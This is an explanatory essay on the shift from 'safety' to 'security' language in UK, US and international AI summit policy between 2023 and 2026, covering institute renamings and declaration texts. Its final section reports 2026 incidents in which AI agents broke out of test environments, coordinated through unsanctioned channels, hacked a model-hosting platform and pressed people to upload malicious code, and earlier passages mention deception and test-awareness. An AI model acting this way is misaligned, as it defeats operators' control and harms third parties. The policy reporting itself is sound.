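# The retreat from safety language in national AI policy after 2024

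## What "safety" and "security" mean in AI policy, and how to tell a new label from a new policy

From 2023, several governments described much of their artificial intelligence (AI) policy as a matter of safety. Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and opened an AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The United States set up an institute of the same name. Between February and June 2025, both governments dropped "safety" from the names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

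People who followed the two institutes closely disagreed about whether anything besides their names had changed. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, promised in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) that the institute's work "won't change", though the same press release ruled out a focus on bias. Opinio Juris' legal commentary *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the renaming as part of a sharp turn away from safety. According to MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the American institute's core mission continuing under a new name. A month later, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not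 Semantics*, read the same step as a deeper change in national priorities. Both sides could cite some facts, because a government can change a name, remit, legal power or testing programme without changing the others.

### Two vocabularies

Safety language is official wording that presents AI policy as preventing harm from AI systems, including unintended harm. Security language presents it as defence against hostile states, criminals and attacks. These definitions are separate from the technical meanings of "safety" and "security", which specialists have not settled.

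The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley meeting, says that AI safety had no universally agreed definition. It defines the term as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental". British safety language therefore covered attacks as well as accidents from the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses an equally broad definition, in which a safe system is one unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction.

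Some computer scientists find that too broad. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose separating the two by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. Their example comes from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob computes it again, and if noise has garbled the text, the two numbers will normally differ. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new one to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. The damage to the message may be identical in both cases, but detecting it takes different tools, and a ministry that considers only deliberate attacks will probably hire different people and commission different tests from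 one that also considers unintended harm.

An AI-assisted cyberattack can be described in the language of either safety or security. Suppose a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and breaks in. This is a safety failure in that the model had a dangerous ability and its safeguards failed, and a security problem in that a criminal attacked a hospital. Under either description, the useful test beforehand is whether the model can find and exploit software flaws, which it often can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Because the same tests serve both purposes, a government can switch the label on its cyber tests without changing them.

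"Safety" and "security" differ in how they treat harm that involves no attacker. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical AI system that is well protected against data breaches but still unsafe because of its built-in biases. The biases harm patients although nobody intends it, and an official whose job is to counter hostile actors has no obvious reason to investigate.

A system that escapes its operators' control is harder to classify, because it may behave much like an intruder even when no outsider is involved. Ten days after announcing the British institute's new name, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. So officials can extend the language of security to a harm with no human enemy behind it, at least when they think the harm is grave enough. They did not extend it to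 bias, which the same letter left to other parts of Kyle's department.

"AI security" also has an older, narrower technical meaning, which adds to the confusion. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the paper that founded the institute, uses the term to mean protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks. By that definition, an "AI Security Institute" would mainly protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. The ministers who chose the name in 2025 mostly meant protecting the country from people who use AI to do harm.

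Specialists now use "security" in both senses and in others. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) set out an agenda for the field based on interviews and a workshop with experts in industry, government and civil society. It ranges from tamper-proof hardware for model weights to AI agents that attack the infrastructure they run on. They also call for consistent terminology. Until that exists, a minister who promises more AI security could mean better physical protection for servers or tests of whether a model helps with nerve agents.

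### Three groups of risk

With words this elastic, it is safer to follow the risks. Most of those that governments discuss fall into three groups.

- **Misuse** means people deliberately using AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or in making biological or chemical weapons.
- **Loss of control** means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably correct or stop.
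- **Social harms** are discrimination, misinformation, manipulation and violations of rights that AI causes or worsens.

The UK government's founding paper for its institute listed all of these among its first priorities for testing. Under loss of control, for instance, it included the ability to deceive human operators, replicate autonomously and adapt to human attempts to intervene. It also listed the strength of a model's safeguards, which is relevant to every group.

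These categories overlap. The same paper grouped large-scale disinformation campaigns with weapons and cybercrime, but put manipulation under societal impacts. Intent is a workable way to sort such cases. A disinformation campaign run by a foreign intelligence service is misuse, while a chatbot that misleads its ordinary users is a social harm. Other documents divide the risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" for effects such as lost jobs and weakened human autonomy, whereas the European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same phrase for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

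The groups are supported by different kinds of evidence. Officials have worried about social harms the longest. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this worry in Britain to a 2016 parliamentary report on robotics and AI, which raised concerns about biased systems. Evidence on misuse has grown quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes steep growth in AI-enabled cyberattacks and sexual abuse material, and models that outscore PhD-level experts on some biochemical benchmarks.

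The case for treating loss of control as a risk rests more on laboratory findings and argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause it. By July 2026, the *Singapore Consensus* called behaviour that undermines human control a major practical challenge for safety testing, but treated it as an early warning of loss of control rather than actual loss of control.

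### Four questions about coverage

How far a government deals with a given risk, its coverage of that risk, comes down to four questions.

1. Does an official text name the risk?
2. Has the government assigned a body to it?
3. Does a duty or a power go with it?
4. Is anyone doing the work, and publishing it?

Naming a risk is the easiest of these. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) scored 684 American federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 on 24 kinds of AI risk. The scores recorded whether a document ignored a risk, mentioned it briefly without a remedy, or set out explicit measures against it. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it set out explicit measures.

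Even a top score shows only what is written in the documents, some of which are proposals rather than enacted texts. Hung and colleagues say they are measuring how much attention a subject gets in documents. They also caution that general laws, which a collection of AI documents leaves out, may already protect people. For example, a discrimination law remains in force even if an AI strategy doesn't mention discrimination.

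The question of which body is responsible matters because governments move work between offices. If one office drops a subject, the first step is to check whether another has picked it up, and with what staff and remit. A junior team with a research grant to award is not equivalent to a laboratory with access to unreleased models.

Duties and powers are easy to confuse with information. A duty requires someone, usually a developer, to do something, such as report test results. A power lets an authority act, for instance by stopping a release. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, has a separate category for failures in which officials can see a problem but lack the authority to act on it. Its examples include AI reporting rules with no power to pause anything, and the rescission of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

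The last question is what the office does in practice. It may have a good remit but no staff, or run excellent tests that no outsider can check. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen would be dangerous, but secrecy also hides poor work. When the British institute changed its name, Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could lead to AI systems being declared fit for defence before they were ready. Outsiders can judge whether this has happened only if the institute publishes some of its work.

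Some researchers put all this on one scale. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades a policy's treatment of a risk as no consideration, a bare mention, some guidelines, clear requirements or a comprehensive framework. This is useful for ranking countries, but it works less well for a government that tests models seriously and requires nothing, or for one that has a strict law and no inspectors. Both cases are common enough that the questions are better kept separate.

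A hypothetical case shows the difference between a new label and a new policy. A ministry has an Office for AI Safety Testing, whose charter covers biological weapons, loss of control and discrimination. Companies voluntarily give the office access to their models, and it publishes its findings. The ministry then renames it the AI Security Office and writes a new charter that mentions only biological weapons. The office still tests models for biological weapons risks and keeps the researchers who study loss of control, but it disbands its discrimination team and stops publishing. The country's equality law, which applies to all employers whether or not they use AI, stays in force.

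| Risk | Does the charter name it? | Which body deals with it? | What duty or power applies? | Does the work go on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes, as before | The renamed office | None, as before | Yes, but in secret |
| Loss of control | No longer | The renamed office, by habit | None, as before | Yes, but in secret |
| Discrimination | No longer | The equality regulator only | Equality law, as before | No |

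The ministry has relabelled its work on biological weapons and closed it to the public. The charter no longer mentions loss of control, but the office still has staff working on it. That may last only until the finance department questions paying for work outside the office's remit. The ministry has made a real cut only to its work on discrimination, although a job applicant whom a biased system rejects can still go to court.

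### The baseline

Any claim that coverage fell should be measured against what policies covered before 2025, which was often less than the official language suggested. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its new institute was "not a regulator". The institute would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, its evaluations were not a pass/fail test, and its access to models depended on companies' pledges. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Britain chose not to regulate the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The government elected in 2024 promised to fill that gap but had not done so when they wrote. Britain was not unusual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described risk management as largely voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn parts of it into law.

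A government whose safety policy consisted of speeches, pledges and voluntary testing can drop the word "safety" without removing any legal duties, because it had imposed none. Headlines about dismantled protections can therefore mislead. The change may still be cause for concern, because voluntary work is the easiest kind to end. No legislature has to vote, and the public may never hear of it.

Whether a new label looks like a new policy also depends on which earlier document it is compared with. In October 2023 the UK government limited its summit to misuse and loss of control, leaving misinformation, bias and discrimination to other forums. A month later, its founding paper for the institute included bias and discrimination among the things to test. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the new name fitted the priorities the team had "always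 focussed on". Only the October paper supports that claim. The November paper is the fairer comparison because it is the institute's own charter, whereas the October paper set the agenda for a two-day meeting. However, the November paper lists only what early evaluations would "likely cover", not what the institute went on to test.

The risks have also changed. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that new AI abilities raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A ministry that moves testers from bias to cyberattacks may therefore be responding to evidence as much as to political fashion. Repeating the loss-of-control tests from 2024 unchanged may now cover that risk less well than it did then, because more models can tell when they are being tested.

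## The Paris AI Action Summit and the change in international summit texts

Governments changed their wording in international declarations as well as in national policy. Between November 2023 and February 2026 they held four international AI summits, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and each ended with a declaration. Many governments signed several of these texts, so comparing them is a fair way to see what those governments were willing to endorse at each point. The hosts' titles give an early indication of the change, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. New Delhi was also the first summit in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

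### What the governments signed

The earliest text has the strongest warnings. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that substantial risks might come from intentional misuse of frontier models or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also called for work on bias, privacy and deceptive content. They said developers of frontier models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous abilities.

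In Seoul, leaders and ministers issued separate texts that differ a great deal. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces them. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity were "interrelated goals". They referred to a "broad range of risks" without naming any, and did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control.

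The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific than anyone had been at Bletchley. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They saw similar dangers in a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also set out to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

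Heads of government dropped catastrophic harm from their joint text at Seoul in May 2024, nine months before Paris, but ministers included it in theirs a day later. The leaders' texts alone are therefore a misleading guide to when the term disappeared. Still, it was at Seoul that leaders began to treat safety as one of several goals. China, which had agreed to the Bletchley text, signed neither of the Seoul ones.

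The Paris text is the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries (including China), the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Their priorities include wider access to AI, a healthy labour market, sustainability and avoiding market concentration. They describe only one risk of AI, its effect on "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see. The statement does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, catastrophic harm or loss of control. The signatories make no new request to companies and only "note" the voluntary commitments from earlier summits.

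The Paris statement still uses the word "safety", but omits nearly everything the word referred to at Bletchley. The word appears four times. Two of these are in a sentence praising the earlier summits, one comes first in a list of subjects for "global reflection", before sustainable development and innovation, and one is in "Trust and Safety", the technology industry's usual name for content moderation. The statement also twice calls for AI that is safe, in strings of adjectives such as "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

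Governments also dropped safety language in New Delhi. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety", "risk" or "harm". The passage closest to the old subject matter, under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", includes a phrase that closely resembles one in the Bletchley Declaration. Governments affirmed in 2023 that deepening their understanding of AI's potential risks was "especially urgent", while in 2026 they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained "important". They wanted "industry-led voluntary measures" from companies.

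The text also refers to a narrow kind of security. The signatories recognised the importance of "security in AI systems", which is closest to the technical sense of protecting the systems themselves from attack. A government could read the phrase more broadly, but the text does not mention people who use AI to attack a country.

| Text | Risks named | Catastrophic harm or loss of control? | What it asks of companies | Signatories |
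|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Misuse, loss of control, cyber, biotechnology, disinformation, bias | Both | Safety testing, openness about plans to limit dangerous abilities | 28 countries and the EU, with the US, UK and China |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | None specifically | Neither | Notes their commitments and "particular responsibility" | 10 countries and the EU, without China |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | "Severe" risks, including loss of control | Safeguards, transparency, help in setting thresholds | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
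| Paris, 2025 | Information integrity | Neither | Nothing new | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US and UK |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None; mentions "security aspects" | Neither | Voluntary measures led by industry | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency at the embassy's count, with the US, UK, China and Russia |

The summit texts indicate that France broadened the agenda beyond frontier risks at Paris, a year before the New Delhi summit. Some accounts wrongly date this change to New Delhi. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), for example, groups Paris with Bletchley and Seoul as meetings that stressed frontier risks, and credits India with the broader agenda. India co-chaired the Paris summit, so the two hosts may have shared the aim from the start.

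The drafts suggest when the changes were made, and possibly who made them. Transformer's *Leaked*, published the week before the Paris summit, includes a draft dated 30 January 2025 that matches the final statement almost word for word, so officials had removed the warnings well before any leader spoke. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) includes a draft of 10 February 2026 that already has the New Delhi passage on security in its final form. The Paris draft came from hosts who had chosen another subject, and the Americans would not sign it. American pressure therefore seems unlikely to explain the missing warnings, although the most quoted speech in Paris was an American attack on safety talk.

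### Two refusals in Paris

The Paris summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, was much larger than Bletchley, to which Britain had invited about 100 people. *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to promote France as a place to build AI, and announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. The European Commission, which changed its approach to its own AI rules that week, also promised public money.

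JD Vance, the American vice president, made the change explicit in his speech on the second day. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," said Vance (2025) in *Remarks*. His subject was "AI opportunity". He argued that AI could bring an industrial revolution comparable to the steam engine, but not if heavy regulation stopped innovators from taking risks. Countries would win the AI future, he said, by building power stations and chip factories rather than by "hand-wringing about safety". He was also suspicious of calls for safety rules because they very often came from companies that already dominated the market. He said governments should therefore ask whether a proposed rule would help the public or the incumbent.

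Large firms sometimes favour rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow, which is a good reason to examine who would bear the cost of a safety law. But the firms' motives have no bearing on whether a model can help to make a pathogen. The concern also had little relevance to the Paris statement, which contained no safety rule for an incumbent to exploit.

Vance accepted some concerns about harm. He promised to stop authoritarian states from using stolen AI for surveillance and military intelligence, and to protect American chips and models from "theft and misuse". Near the end he added that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". He attacked safety language while using security language, and the dangers he took seriously came from foreign adversaries. He did not mention AI systems acting against their operators' intentions.

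The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain, by contrast, objected to what the statement left out. The minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government had agreed with much of the text, but that the statement gave too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

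Headlines tended to treat the US and UK refusals as one. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) implies in its headline that both countries had declined to make a safety commitment that the signatories made, although the article correctly calls the document a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. A government that cared about dangerous models had little to gain from signing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, even urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious.

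The headlines also made the refusals look more unusual than they were. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had all agreed to the Bletchley text, but none of them is on the Canadian list of Paris signatories. The other 22 Bletchley countries, including France, Germany, Japan and China, signed in Paris. The Paris text left out the warnings they had agreed to in 2023, yet they drew less criticism for signing it than Britain did for refusing.

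Opinions differed on whether Britain's stated reasons were the real ones. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, found it hard to tell what in the statement the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied following Washington, but the trade body UKAI welcomed the decision partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK institute, had told Transformer that Britain should strongly consider not signing if the Americans declined to. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, interprets the refusal more favourably, as a possible defence of the Bletchley legacy against a weaker text.

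Britain's official explanation for not signing the Paris declaration in 2025, that it said too little about national security and global governance, is incomplete. In 2026 Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has nothing about national security and even less about global governance. The government may have lowered its expectations of summits in the meantime. Agreement with Washington may also have mattered more in Paris than ministers admitted, since the two countries signed together in New Delhi. Neither of these explanations is proven.

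The reported American objections better explain why the United States did not sign in Paris. The New Delhi text, which it did sign, does not mention inclusivity, diversity or gender equality. It replaces the Paris commitment to sustainable AI with a passage on energy efficiency, and it mentions respect for "national sovereignty". American support therefore did not depend on security language, or at least not on that alone. The Americans had objected to much of the progressive vocabulary that the French hosts had used in place of safety language.

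### The quarrel over the agenda

In a statement published by the AI company Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". He urged attention to the security dangers of advanced AI, from weapons to the "autonomous risks" of the systems themselves, and predicted that extremely capable systems might arrive by 2026 or 2027. He also wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. Anthropic is the sort of established company Vance had in mind, and it is fair to be suspicious of its interests. But Bradley, who was not working for what Vance would have called an incumbent AI company while at the UK institute, also complained that the draft had nothing concrete on government testing.

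Others disliked the statement for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. *Devoid of any meaning* (Davies, 2025) quotes David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, as saying that it did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms". Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique complained that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more". These complaints suggest that the hosts had not moved attention from hypothetical disasters to discrimination and other present harms.

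The hosts had a serious case for a wider agenda. Bletchley had gathered a small group of countries to discuss models that only a few of them could build. For most of the world, the more pressing question was whether they would have any access to the technology. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" in a speech published by the United Nations. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, the French and Indian chairs of the working group on governance, describes seven months of meetings among 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The chairs' stated aim was to look at governance through a "broad lens" that still included safety frameworks.

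The summit also produced concrete results. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) announced a coalition of 91 partners, including 37 technology companies. The signatories of the declaration welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, which even some critics of the text liked. Macron promised to cut red tape but did not simply adopt Vance's position on regulation. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he told the summit, DW reported.

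*The Paris AI Summit*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, calls the summit "a missed opportunity", as Amodei did, but welcomes the move away from the "AI safety" rhetoric of existential threats. Transformer reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence".

Calling AI risks "science fiction" went too far even in February 2025. No AI system had escaped its operators' control and caused a disaster, but researchers had already published laboratory evidence of models deceiving their users. The phrase does not fit misuse at all, because criminals and hostile states exist and governments were preparing for biological attacks long before AI.

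The Bletchley participants warned of catastrophe, asked for bias mitigation and promised help to developing countries in a single declaration, which also weakens the claim that Paris had to drop the old subject to make room for new ones. The Paris text is similar in scope but mentions neither catastrophe nor bias. It refers to human rights, gender equality and consumer protection only as topics for further discussion. The text therefore still mentions social harms, but it does not add the remedies that would have justified the change of subject.

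### What continued outside the declarations

Three projects from the first two summits did not depend on leaders repeating their warnings. In the best known, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 16 companies promised in Seoul to write safety frameworks by the Paris summit. These documents explain how a developer will recognise and limit severe risks from its models. CSIS found that many companies had complied by then, though it gives no number. None of them presented its framework at the summit, where they showed new products instead.

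"Many" is a weak measure of compliance, and a company can publish a framework that requires little of it. Still, the commitments produced documents that outsiders could read and compare, which the leaders' statement did not. They survived the change of wording because companies had made them and could carry them out without a new summit declaration. Because they were voluntary, a company that stops following them breaks no law. This was why Amodei asked governments to enforce transparency about the companies' plans. The Paris signatories did no more than "note" the commitments.

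The second project is a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, coordinated it with about 100 contributors. At Seoul, ministers welcomed an interim version and looked forward to a full one before Paris. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out a week before the Paris summit and covered catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The leaders in Paris did not mention it in their statement, but they reaffirmed plans for a separate scientific panel at the United Nations.

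The report continued anyway, and its 2026 edition still has "safety" in the title and treats loss of control as a risk. The change in political wording seems to have had little effect on the report's content, but it probably affected the audience. A minister who wanted to act on the first report could have cited the Seoul ministers' request for it, whereas the Paris text offered no such support.

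The third project, an international network of government institutes, began with a promise at Bletchley to support shared research on frontier safety. In Seoul, ten governments and the EU agreed to launch a network of "safety institutes", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Their statement of intent listed possible tasks for the network, such as exchanging information about models' abilities and risks, monitoring incidents and building tests together.

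Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration mentions these institutes. The New Delhi signatories took note of an "International Network of AI for Science Institutions", but despite the similar name, its purpose is to speed up the use of AI in research. Britain renamed its institute three days after the Paris summit, and the United States followed in June. Those decisions mattered far more to the institutes' network than any summit text could, because national governments pay the institutes' staff and decide what they test.

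### What the missing words cost

Governments stopped naming misuse and loss of control in the main summit declaration in Paris, and in New Delhi they stopped naming risks at all. This is a clear loss on the first of the four questions about coverage, whether an official text names the risk. The losses on the other three questions are smaller, mainly because summits had never provided much in those areas.

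No summit created a body with authority over AI companies. The Seoul ministers came closest when they affirmed the "unique role" of safety institutes in cooperation on risk, but national governments had created those institutes. The declarations also imposed no legal duties. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) treats the Paris text as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. The Bletchley declaration of 2023 gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" but set no penalty for ignoring it, before or after Paris.

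The change in the summit texts most clearly set back the work on risk thresholds begun in Seoul. Ministers there had planned to define the point at which a model's risks become severe, with proposals to follow at the Paris summit. The leaders in Paris neither adopted thresholds nor set a later date for them. The Australian Department of Industry's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* describes the Paris text as building on Bletchley and Seoul. The text does praise those meetings, but it does not continue the work on thresholds. That work might have failed anyway, because governments would have had to agree on how to measure dangerous abilities. If it had succeeded, regulators and institutes in several countries could have used the same thresholds, and companies would have found it harder to set their own.

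The change also made loss of control harder to raise in diplomacy. The United States and China had both agreed to the Bletchley wording in 2023, when they agreed on little else about AI, so officials in either country could cite it when they proposed talks on the subject. They still can, because nobody has revoked the declaration and the Paris signatories praised the summit that produced it. But they now have to explain why governments left the subject out in 2025 and again in 2026.

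Finally, the companies no longer had a deadline. In Seoul they had promised frameworks by the next summit, and the upcoming public event gave slower firms a reason to finish. Neither later declaration calls for companies to report on whether they followed those frameworks, or sets a date for stronger ones.

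## The United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after his government refused to sign the Paris declaration. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but said that Britain could not enjoy the benefits of AI unless it mitigated the risks. His department issued a press release the same day. On 24 February, Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, and made a written statement to Parliament. The February texts differ slightly, and none matches what the previous government promised in 2023.

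### What the government dropped, added and left out

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had given the institute a broad remit. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute's founding paper gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and included both safety and security in its remit. Kyle narrowed the remit to "serious AI risks with security implications".

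| Subject | Testing priorities, November 2023 | Announcement, 14 February 2025 | Letter and statement, 24 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Strength of models' safeguards | Yes | No mention | No mention |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | No mention | No mention |
| Bias | Yes | Explicitly not a focus | Explicitly not a focus |
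| Loss of control | Yes | No mention | Yes, as a risk of the future |

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The government said the team's work would include AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also listed defence and security partners: the Laboratory for AI Security Research, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. These ties were not entirely new. In 2023 the government had argued that only a state could test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, spoke in 2025 of a "deepening partnership" with the security community.

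Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Anyone can download an open model's weights, so its developer cannot withdraw the model or reliably stop people from removing its safeguards.

The government described the cut in two ways. In the press release and the letter, it said the institute "will not focus" on bias or freedom of speech, which sounds like a decision about the future. In the parliamentary statement, Kyle wrote that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which sounds like a description of its existing work. The second wording is more consistent with a promise that nothing would change.

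It was strange to rule out freedom of speech, since it was never among the 2023 testing priorities. Ministers may have been thinking of Washington, where many conservatives regard work on misinformation and bias as censorship. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform public services*, saw the revised mission as part of a British effort to align with President Trump. The timing fits that reading, but Kyle did not give it as a reason in his letter or his statement. In the letter, he said the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations".

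The press release did not mention loss of control. Meyer, reporting on the release, concluded that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the possibility of "AI running amok". That was a reasonable inference at the time, but ten days later, on 24 February, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report* on risks that come from the models themselves and told Parliament that the institute would be "critical to this mission". He assigned no team or programme to these risks, whereas criminal misuse had received a team on the first day.

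### Was it true that the work "won't change"?

Hogarth supported Kyle's assurance, saying that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". The institute was at first too small to cover its whole remit in depth. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) reported having two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations, and it had four broad areas to test.

Still, Hogarth's account leaves out the institute's earlier work on social questions, which Meyer points to, such as whether AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases when transport and emergency services use it. The institute had invited grant applications on these subjects, but that is much less than a testing programme, and it is less clear how much testing for bias the institute had done by 2025. Bias was probably a minor part of its work. But until February 2025 its researchers could have expanded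 that part if they found something worrying. Afterwards, they would have had to explain why they were working on a subject the minister had ruled out.

The institute's later work supports Kyle better on misuse. In May 2026 it published results on how long a cyber task the leading models can finish reliably. Since late 2024, that length had been doubling every five months. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the newest models were well above that trend. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has also found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release.

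The AI Security Institute has also followed Kyle's instruction about open models. On its website, it describes a comparison of the cyber abilities of open and closed models. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government worried about criminals can use this gap to estimate how long it has to prepare before an ability becomes available in a model that no company controls.

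The institute also kept studying persuasion, although none of the February texts mentions it. It ran large-scale experiments on how conversational AI changes people's minds and published the results in the journal *Science*. In 2023 the government had listed persuasion both as an ability that malicious people could exploit and as an effect on society, so researchers can justify the same experiment on either ground. Research on bias fits only the second, because bias usually has no hostile actor behind it.

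Kyle's promise was therefore mostly accurate for misuse and for the social harms that an enemy could exploit. On bias, he announced that the institute's remit would change but denied that its work would, which is true only to the extent that the institute had done little work on bias. The institute's page on the UK government's website now gives its mission as providing governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". This statement contains neither "safety" nor "security", and it would cover bias if ministers had not said otherwise.

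### Loss of control comes back by name

The subject missing from the Munich press release took up much of the institute's attention in 2026. In July, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test, coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah described the case in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) and asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

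Narayan reported to Parliament on 7 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself had each had incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. One agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through unintended channels. Some agents tried to get people to do things for them, such as uploading malicious code.

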